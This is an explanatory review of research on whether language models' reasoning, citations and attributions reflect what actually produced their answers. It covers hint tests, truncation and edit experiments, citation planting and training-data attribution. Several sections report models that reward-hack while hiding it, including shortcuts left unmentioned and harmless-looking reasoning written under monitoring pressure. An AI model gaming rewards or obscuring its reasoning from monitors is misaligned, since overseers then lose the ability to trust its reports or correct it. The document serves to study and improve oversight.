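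Whether an explanation passes such a test depends on which changes the researchers try. If every hotel near the station in their test is also cheap, an explanation based on distance will predict the model's choices well even if the model uses only price. To detect this, the researchers would have to vary distance and price separately. Zaman and Srivastava add that an explanation can predict the answer and still omit a planted hint. Only a test that removed the hint would reveal the omission.

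*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turns the check into a training method. Barez and colleagues cite it among attempts to train models to reason faithfully, and say these attempts have had partial success.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithful reasoning as one case of a more general requirement, that a model's descriptions of itself should match its behaviour across many inputs. They point out that training can improve the match by changing either the descriptions or the behaviour. If a model reports that it ignores a user's opinions but its answers follow them, developers can train it to report their influence or train it to ignore them. However, if an earlier answer followed an opinion and its explanation denied this, that explanation would remain false even after the model was trained to ignore opinions.

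### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Developers might hope to improve a model's conduct by penalising reasoning that reveals bad intentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, applying a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning too. Reward hacking means earning a high score without properly doing the task.

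*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

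Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 in an equal number of tasks at the end, in line with the 26% increase. The number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Someone who monitored only the hacking-related terms would still have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although the runs were small. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Barez and colleagues cite a similar result from 2025, when Baker and colleagues deliberately based part of a model's reward on monitoring its reasoning. The model learned to write harmless-looking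 reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

Reasoning can become misleading even if nobody penalises a model for admitting what it did. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded using hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to take shortcuts while their chains of thought described solving the problem properly. This happened when training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving too far from its original behaviour. The original model probably would rarely have written that it planned to cheat, so the penalty may have favoured reasoning that resembled honest work.

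## Experiments that edit the written reasoning and observe the answer

Researchers can edit the written reasoning and observe the answer while leaving the prompt alone, whereas a hint test changes the prompt and checks whether the reasoning mentions the change. If the answer depends on a recorded step, deleting or falsifying that step should change the answer in a way a reader could predict. If the answer stays the same whatever the step contains, the model probably did not need the step.

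### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrases and dots

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four edits that later studies still use. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks, where its reasoning averaged four sentences.

- *Truncation.* They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
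- *Added mistakes.* A second model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error, and the original model continued from there.
- *Paraphrase.* A second model reworded the start of the reasoning without seeing the question. If accuracy fell, the exact wording might have carried hidden information.
- *Filler.* They replaced all the reasoning with dots. If accuracy rose compared with answering at once, the extra computing time alone might explain part of the benefit of reasoning.

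In one algebra question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model used the false figure and got 6%, which was not an option, and then chose 4.67%. The edit affected the answer, but not quite as a reader would have predicted, since 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

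Lanham and colleagues scored their truncation experiments by plotting how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the reasoning remained, then taking the area above the curve. The score is 0 if cutting the text never changes the answer, and it rises as the answer depends on more of the text. They scored the experiments that added mistakes the same way.

| Task | Truncation score | Added-mistakes score | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
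|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

On AQuA, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. It changed the answer least often on three school science tasks, less than 10% of the time, probably because the model could already answer most of the questions without it. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy, so many of the changes must have been from right to wrong or from one wrong option to another.

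On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models tend to produce less faithful reasoning, but their results show only that the larger model needed the written reasoning less. A model that can add two numbers without writing anything may still write down the method it used, and Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can be faithful.

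Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, and dots did not improve it.

*LIFT* (2025) expresses truncation as a change in probability. For a question *q*, an answer *a* and reasoning steps *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the score of step *i* is

log *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) − log *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ᵢ₋₁).

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after the full reasoning but only 0.3 if the text stops before step 4. The score of step 4 is log 3, or about 1.1. Because truncation removes step 4 and everything after it, this score combines the effect of step 4 with that of later steps.

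### Unnatural edits and duplicate supports

To test a single step, researchers usually have to replace it, and the replacement may be unlike anything the model would write. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted sentences such as "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus", which they acknowledge no model would write spontaneously. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the odd sentence while still relying on its usual steps. *Thought Branches* (2025) avoids this problem by having the model write new text from a chosen point many times and comparing the results. In decision-making tasks, sentences inserted from outside had small and unstable effects compared with the model's own alternatives.

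A model might also disregard an edit because it recognises tampering. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models detected edits with only modest accuracy, and about as well in another model's reasoning as in their own. Deliberate rejection is therefore unlikely to explain most cases where an edit leaves the answer unchanged. But an odd sentence could affect what a model writes next even if the model cannot identify the edit when asked.

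*LIFT* uses truncation as an independent check because truncation inserts no false step. But truncation is also not entirely natural, since it forces the model to answer at a point where it would normally have kept writing.

The other difficulty is overdetermination, where more than one calculation is enough to produce the answer. If a model works out a train's arrival time in two separate ways, deleting either calculation leaves the answer unchanged. Deleting both might change it, but if it doesn't, the model may have redone the calculation from the prompt, or the network may have backup pathways.

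A model can also respond to the edited text without changing its answer, for example by pointing out the planted error and fixing it. Jia and Mu separate these cases from those where the model silently continues with correct reasoning, but the boundary is hard to draw. The share of correct continuations classed as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions given to the language model that sorted the cases.

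### Two paths from prompt to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give these tests a more general form. Information can travel from the prompt *P* through the chain of thought *C* to the answer *A*, or it can go directly from *P* to *A*. They require a faithful chain of thought to have three properties:

- *Sufficiency.* The text determines the answer, so that little uncertainty about *A* remains for someone who knows *C*. In symbols, the entropy *H*(*A* | *C*) is low.
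- *Completeness.* Once *C* is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to 0.
- *Necessity.* Changing *C* changes *A*.

Sufficiency is measured by giving a separate model only the reasoning and calculating its uncertainty about the answer, expressed as entropy. The entropy is 1 bit if the model considers two options equally likely, and 0.47 bits if it gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

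One way to measure whether the reasoning is necessary for the answer is to block the model from using the reasoning when it answers, then calculate how far the answer probabilities move. The shift is 0 bits if the probabilities stay the same, and 0.53 bits if they go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5. A second method is to estimate how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the network's representation of each word, then calculate what share of the total sensitivity comes from the reasoning.

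A rationalisation can have all three properties. For example, a professor's hint might lead a model to write a bad argument for option C that omits the hint, and the model might then take its answer from that argument.

Jia and colleagues checked their measures on two models, using cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. As expected, the sufficiency measure and the sensitivity measures ranked Qwen higher, but the measure that blocks the reasoning ranked it lower. Jia and colleagues attribute this to a bias in that measure. Another possible explanation is that a model can mention a hint but still take the answer directly from the prompt, so blocking the reasoning would change little. With only two models to rank, a meaningless measure would have a 50% chance of getting the order right.

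Researchers have also changed how models learn. In the most stable of their four methods, only the positions occupied by the reasoning text contribute directly to updates to the model's weights. On one task, models had to repair faulty code but could earn full reward by storing the answers to the visible tests in a lookup table. With ordinary training, models often did this and almost never revealed it in their reasoning. With three of the four new methods, the lookup table appeared in the reasoning much more often, but the models kept cheating.

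On arithmetic problems with hints, all four methods made the hinted number appear in the reasoning more often. Some of these appearances could be false calculations that ended in that number and never mentioned a hint. In a third experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints, tested it with wrong hints, and also counted explicit acknowledgements of the hints. Acknowledgements became rarer during ordinary training but stayed stable under the new method, while both versions followed wrong hints about equally often.

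### Steps that look important

Readers of a chain of thought usually assume that some steps mattered more than others. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers can identify those steps from the text. The readers were language models, so the results may not apply to people.

To measure a step's actual importance, the researchers had the model complete its solution 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, then compared the share of completions that reached the original answer. They called a step consequential if it changed this share by more than 10 percentage points and their statistical test gave at least 95% confidence in the change. One geometry solution included two checks for a suspected error. Rechecking the problem's set-up made no difference, but rechecking the coordinates of one point raised the share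 from about 52% to 94%.

The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and each model wrote 1,800 solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model's solutions, about 2% of steps were consequential. Untrained readers did poorly at finding these steps. On a standard retrieval score, even the best reader scored at most a sixth of the estimated maximum, which is below a perfect score because the measurements of importance are noisy.

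Du and colleagues then trained readers on examples whose importance had been measured. The table shows what share of the steps these readers ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential.

| Solutions | Problems | Trained readers | Estimated maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | From the training benchmarks | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Wrong answer | From a new benchmark | 55–72% | 61–62% |
| Right answer | From the training benchmarks | 8–16% | 72% |
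| Right answer | From a new benchmark | 18–29% | 56% |

The readers may have done well at finding the steps that mattered in wrong answers partly because the step was often the one where the model gave its final answer. In correct solutions, they mostly failed to find these steps.

This does not prove that the correct solutions were unfaithful. Du and colleagues measure how much a step improves on what the model would otherwise have written. If a model evaluating a logical expression always calculates the same subexpression next, that step has no measured importance, even though replacing it with a false value might change the answer. Their figures are better evidence that reading a solution is an unreliable way to find the decisive step than that the answer did not depend on the text.

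They also combined their method with a hint test on 100 moral judgements. At least one step was consequential in 58% of one model's responses without a hint, compared with 15% of its responses with one. In the other 85% of hinted responses, the model's answer was almost certain to stay the same from the first step onward, including when a step mentioned the hint.

### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

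In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues repeated the truncation test on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They interrupted the reasoning at different points and made the model answer immediately. They also gave the same partial text to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether it indicated an answer yet. If the interrupted model already gives its final answer but the text does not indicate one, the model reached that answer before its written reasoning showed it.

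On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the models could usually give their final answer near the start of their reasoning, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the models' accuracy was near chance when they were forced to answer at the start, and it improved gradually as the reasoning continued.

Boppana and colleagues compared how fast forced answers and the outside reader's predictions improved as the text grew. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in rate was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond, where 0 means that both improved at the same rate. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.334 on MMLU and 0.185 on GPQA-Diamond.

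A probe, a small program trained to predict the answer from activity inside the network, gave similar results. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. That text may contain correct facts about the term, but it presents the answer as undecided when it was already settled.

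The probe can be confident before the model's answer is settled. On a question about Python, it reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for an older version. The model then identified the version the question specified and changed its answer. Stopping the model before then would have cut off this correction. Across DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers, reconsiderations, backtracking and sudden realisations were about half as frequent per step when the probe was confident throughout, so such passages often reflect real uncertainty.

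Du and colleagues found that 61% of a small model's solutions were likely to end correctly from the first step when its reasoning mode was on, compared with 24% when it was off. They describe such problems as "effectively solved before the response begins". But the model could still write out the rest of the solution each time, so it may have worked out the answer as it wrote, as a pupil does with long division on paper. Forced answers are better evidence that an answer is already settled, because they leave the model almost no room to work it out.

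### When the text is part of the computation

On hard problems there is good reason to expect the answer to depend on the text. A language model computes each new word with a fixed number of layers. Nwadike and colleagues argue that it therefore cannot, in general, carry out an arbitrarily long search before writing a word. If it writes down intermediate results, it can read them back and continue from them. For example, to add eight two-digit numbers, Lanham's model wrote the four pairwise sums 181, 140, 79 and 92 and then added those. Nwadike and colleagues cite a proof that an idealised model can simulate a computation with any given number of steps if it is allowed to write enough words. The proof does not show that a trained model uses its text this way.

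Emmons and colleagues defended a version of this position in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). As Du and colleagues summarise it, reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. This fits the low truncation scores on school science and the gradual improvement on GPQA-Diamond.

Jia and Mu tested the effect of task difficulty. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, corrupted one reasoning step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The answer became wrong in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Gemma's normal accuracy on these tasks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

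Some of the wrong answers on hard questions may have been unrelated to the planted error, since a model that answers a hard question correctly once can fail on the next attempt. However, words from the corrupted step reappeared more often in continuations that ended in a wrong answer than in those that ended in a correct one, which suggests that the error often contributed.

In Jia and Mu's statistical model, task difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8%. But their figures for multistep arithmetic suggest that the kind of edit can matter a great deal. Changing a number or an operation, which later steps need, made the answer wrong in 64.5% of cases, whereas edits such as false analogies and confident assertions, which later steps often don't need, did so in at most 24.2%.

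Written reasoning can also control actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another in which the agent had acted differently. The agent gave the action that matched the reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action that matched the prompt. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), researchers swapped the objects named in a robot's instruction or in its written reasoning. Correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to a false instruction, while false reasoning lowered the success rate by 20.8 points when the instruction was correct.

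These experiments support Emmons and colleagues' claim that the text affects the answer, but they do not establish that the text discloses everything else that affected it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) makes this point about selecting cases where a model needs its chain of thought. Selecting such cases makes it more likely that the text contributes to the answer, but the model may also use computation that the text does not describe.

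### Text that helps whatever it means

A model may even benefit from text with no relevant meaning. Filler dots did not help in Lanham and colleagues' 2023 experiments, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports gains in newer models. On questions that required adding two recalled facts, 50 dots after the question raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a task about the positions of letters, either kind of filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70%. Filler before the question did not help, which suggests that the models used the extra token positions to work on a question they had already read.

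Deleting the dots would therefore lower accuracy, which under the edit test means that the answers depended on them. But a row of dots does not show which facts the model recalled or added. Ordinary sentences could also serve partly as filler while the model carries out other computation that they do not describe.

Valmeekam (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, compares models trained from scratch on problems with formally checkable solutions. Some were trained on correct reasoning followed by the correct solution, and others on reasoning unrelated to the problem followed by the correct solution. The two groups performed about equally well, and those trained on unrelated reasoning did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Even models trained only on correct reasoning sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*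 (2025) therefore warns against assuming that readable text has a causal connection to the solution.

Valmeekam's models learned a narrow task from specially prepared data, so this result shows that such behavior is possible but not that it is common in general language models. Experiments that paraphrase the reasoning or change its numbers provide some evidence that its ordinary meaning often matters. Lanham's model kept its accuracy when its reasoning was reworded without changing the meaning, and Gemma often went wrong when someone altered a number that later steps needed. Dots could not show this second effect, because they contain no number to alter.

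## Experiments on cited sources and training documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages relevant to a question and places them in a language model's prompt. The model then writes an answer, often citing one of the passages by number after each sentence.

A reader may take a citation number to mean that the cited passage supports the sentence, was in the model's input, and influenced the answer. Only an experiment can show whether the passage influenced the answer, as with a page in an agent's log.

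Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate the problem with an example. A model receives two documents and the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One document states that the capital is Berlin, and the other praises Berlin's night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. It may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then cited a document that agreed. The output is the same either way. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation.

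Under one definition, a citation is faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it. But when a model misreads a page and cites it, the citation can correctly identify the source of the mistake even though the page doesn't support the statement. It is therefore more useful to assess support and influence separately.

### Removing a document

A removal test measures influence in four steps:

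1. Give the model the question and all the retrieved documents, and record the probability of each possible answer.
2. Delete one document and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.
3. Ask again and record the new probabilities.
4. Calculate how far the probabilities moved, then put the document back and repeat the test with the next one.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, define a document's influence as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. If *p*(*a*) is the probability of answer *a* with every document present and *p*′(*a*) is its probability with one document removed, the divergence is the sum over all answers of

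*p*(*a*) × log₂ [*p*(*a*) / *p*′(*a*)].

Suppose a model is asked where a ferry leaves from. With the timetable, it gives "pier 4" a probability of 0.9 and "pier 7" a probability of 0.1. Without the timetable, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The timetable's influence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4), or about 0.33 bits. "Pier 4" is the most probable answer either way, so someone who compared only the written answers might conclude that the timetable had no influence.

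Removal can also miss influence when two documents contain the same fact. If a second page gives the same pier, deleting either page alone leaves the answer unchanged, so both get a score of zero. This overdetermination problem is common in practice. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested for it in long visual documents by masking the places where a fact appeared. For 41–56% of items, masking one place left the answer unchanged, but masking every copy changed it.

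One remedy is to remove documents in different combinations and calculate Shapley values, which come from game theory. A document's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of adding the documents. Suppose the probability of "pier 4" is 0.2 with neither page and 0.9 with either or both. Whichever page comes first adds 0.7 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.35. This correctly gives both pages some credit, but deleting only one of them would leave the probability at 0.9 rather than lower it by 0.35. The calculation needs so many combinations that it is feasible only for a few documents, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes.

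### ProvenAI's four labels

ProvenAI combines the removal test with the list of citations and gives each retrieved document one of four labels:

| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

The software that ran the model did not provide probabilities, so Faizan and Alharthi instead scored each removal from 0 to 1 by how much it changed the answer. Changes in the answer's words counted for 80% of the score and changes in its citations for 20%.

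Faizan and Alharthi's full run covered 7,405 questions. The model answered 53.5% of them correctly, and its citations scored 71.6% for agreement with the benchmark's list of supporting documents. They skipped the removal test in this run because it would have needed about eleven model runs per question. Their evidence for a gap between citation and influence is therefore a single worked example.

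In that example, the model was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited the two documents on the benchmark's list. The removal test labelled one of them "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation". Of the eight documents the model did not cite, the test labelled seven "uncited influential" and one "low influence".

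These labels are less informative than they sound. The threshold is normally the median score for the question, so about half the documents count as influential however large or small their effects are. In this example the ten scores averaged 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest must have been at least 0.65, and removing the "hallucinated" source therefore changed the output a great deal. When nearly every removal has such a large effect, the model may be rewriting its answer after any change to the prompt. Faizan and Alharthi could test this by replacing an irrelevant document with another irrelevant one.

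### Planting words in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested citations by adding text instead of removing it. They took a short statement from an answer by Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, appended it to a different document, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

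Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026). Their baseline model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered each question from five passages and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the model's answer into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, then ran the model again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added four words of that sentence to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

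The control is to run the same prompt without the planted words and subtract the rate at which the model cites the passage anyway. In the main version of the test this rate is zero, because deleting the words restores the original prompt and the model always gives the same output for the same prompt. The control matters more when the altered passage is one the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation of that passage counts, the model cited it in 100% of cases without planting, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages it already cited, and in 79–90% of cases after planting. Without the control, the 79–90% rate could be mistaken for evidence of widespread post-rationalisation.

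For the main version, the table gives the percentage of sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage. The first three question sets use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web text.

| Model | NQ | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.0 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
| Search-R1 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| ReSearch | 14.1 | 7.5 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| R-Search | 14.7 | 12.2 | 18.6 | 5.9 |

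Khan and Bhuyan describe the baseline result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based questions. Across all three sets, the figure is 145 of 1,123 sentences, or about one in eight. This is much lower than the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found, but they used a different model and different planted phrases, and counted only reruns in which the planted statement reappeared in the answer.

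The other three rows show search agents that developers trained from the baseline model by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when a program judged the final answer correct. None was significantly better than the baseline, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth, by 3.0 percentage points. The study would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, so it cannot rule out a small improvement. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they had learned to run their own searches. Still, the result is unsurprising, because a correct answer earned the full reward even if its citation was wrong.

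These percentages measure how easily matching words can redirect a citation, not how many of the original citations were unfaithful. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article it first cited. Conversely, a model that ignored the planted words might still have answered from memory. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered passage contains words from the claim, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to use the passages literally. They did not check a sample by hand. A more direct test of the first citation would be to change the actor's name in the article and see whether the answer changes.

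### How a model produces a citation

If copied words can change which source a model cites, the model may be choosing citations partly by matching words. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for such a process inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question once with a document that answered it and once with an unrelated one. In their example, the useful document for a question about the capital of Uganda is "Kampala is the capital of Uganda."

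They then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into the other. After each copy, they measured whether the model was more likely to follow its answer with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or with a full stop.

An early layer changed how the network represented "Uganda" in the document, and this information then reached the word "Uganda" in the question. The question's wording was identical in both runs, yet copying the internal values at that word was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. The values apparently encoded that the same name had appeared in the document. Many components in the middle layers also contributed. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but no single component could reliably produce a citation.

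The internal values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences on the citation, although late layers did gather information at that position. One might expect a stronger influence if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss could also change citations while barely affecting answers. They restored over 90% of missing citations by multiplying the outputs of the components that promoted citation by 1.2. A developer could therefore make a model cite more often without making it rely more on its sources.

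This suggests that the citation and the answer come from partly separate processes, but van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer, so the two processes may share components. Their experiment also leaves unclear whether the model cites a document because it names the right country or because it gives the capital. The useful document did both, while the unrelated one presumably did neither. Testing a document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would make this clearer.

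### Matching an answer to training text

When a model answers from memory, the relevant source is somewhere in its training data. But as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a model's parameters do not link to that data by default.

One approach is to search the training data for passages from the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest model, the system searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch to estimate how likely the stretch is to occur by chance, keeps the least likely ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It ranks the documents with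 BM25, a standard search formula that scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight. The slowest part, finding the matches and retrieving the documents, takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

If the model writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", a user can open a training document with the same words and judge whether its source is reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output or as a citation for it. The model might have learned the phrase from other documents, or put it together from several.

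A document can also influence an answer without sharing its wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of a piece of code first after the variables were renamed. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced a model's moral judgements and found 86% of the matched tokens in its intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its decisions. Decisions are usually short, so there was little text to match, but they are what a user would most want to trace.

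### Estimating what training on a document changed

An influence function estimates how a model's output would differ if developers had trained it without a particular document. Retraining once per document would be far too expensive, so the method uses gradients. A gradient indicates how to change each of the model's weights to make a given text more probable. If *g*(*q*) is the gradient for the output being traced and *g*(*z*) is the gradient for a training document, the influence of *z* on *q* is

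*g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*).

The matrix *H* describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. Suppose a model has only two weights and *H* makes no difference. The output's gradient is (3, 1), document A's is (2, 0) and document B's is (0, −2). A scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, so training on A should make the output more probable. B scores −2, so training on B should make it less probable. For a language model, *H* is too large to calculate exactly. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens.

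*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared TrackStar, a gradient method, with BM25 on an 8-billion-parameter model. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that affected the model's prediction of it. The researchers measured this effect by training the model for one more step on each passage and checking whether the correct answer became more probable. This test measures a passage's effect on the finished model, which may differ from its effect during the original training. In larger models, the passages that affected a prediction were more likely to state the fact.

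### How well text matches and influence estimates agree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets. It measured how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same type, such as two gradient methods. No pairing of a word-matching method with a gradient method averaged above 65%.

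Word matching often picked documents that shared stock phrases from the instructions, while gradient methods tended to pick documents that called for a similar kind of response. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models without the selected documents, so their results show that the methods select different documents but not which method is right.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed every training sentence they could find with a certain property, trained a second model on the rest, and kept the test cases that only the original model got right. They checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores had the property. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% did. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while BM25 scored 100%. Many of the high-scoring sentences without the property were still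 relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee".

Facts were harder to trace. With a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the sentences ranked in the top ten named both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% named just one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sentences that name only one part are not necessarily mistakes. For less common names, Sindlinger and colleagues had also removed such sentences before retraining, so we cannot tell from their results which kind of sentence the model needed.

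The retraining also shows how much duplication there is in training data. The original Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts its training data supported. The retrained model failed on only 261 of these and still answered about 400 correctly. It may have learned them from sentences the filter missed, or guessed correctly from related facts. Removing every sentence the filter could find often left the answer unchanged, so removing a single document will usually reveal even less about where an answer came from.

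## Measurements inside the model

If a model's answer stays the same when its prompt, written reasoning or training data is changed, the experiment does not show how the model produced that answer. Researchers with access to the network can look inside it for the intermediate steps. Their most detailed account of a single output is usually an attribution graph.

### Building an attribution graph

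A language model processes text in layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the information held at each word. Many neurons in the feed-forward part respond to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, a wider network that gives nearly the same output as the feed-forward part but has only a few active units at a time. They call each unit a feature and label it, for instance as "Texas", by looking at the texts that activate it.

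Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, adapted the method from language models to image generators. Leaving aside details specific to images, it has five steps:

1. Run the original model on one prompt and save its internal values.
2. Put the transcoders in place of the feed-forward parts. Wherever a transcoder's output differs from the original, add the difference back as an error term. Hold the attention pattern and the rescaling of values fixed at what they were in the saved run.
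3. Make a node for each active feature, each piece of the input and each error term.
4. Calculate how much each node contributes to the nodes after it, and record this as the weight of a link.
5. Delete the nodes and links with the least influence.

The replacement model from the second step gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, because the error terms make up for what the transcoders miss. Influences in the replacement model also add up. The weight of a link from a source *s* to a target *t* is *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is the source's activity and *w*ₛₜ is its influence on the target per unit of activity.

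Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives a total input of 10. A "Texas" feature with activity 2 and weight 2.5 contributes 5, a "capital" feature with activity 1.5 and weight 2 contributes 3, and an error term contributes the remaining 2. A fifth of the input therefore came from something the transcoders missed, and the graph doesn't identify what it was. The graph also takes the attention pattern as given, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the question, but not why the model moved it there.

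Mazur and colleagues kept the nodes that accounted for 80% of the influence on the target, then the links that covered 98% of what remained. This typically left about 400 nodes and 27,000 to 41,000 links, far too many to read. They built about 150 graphs, inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each, and kept a graph if it led to a testable hypothesis. The short diagram in a publication is therefore the result of several selections, first by a program and then by people.

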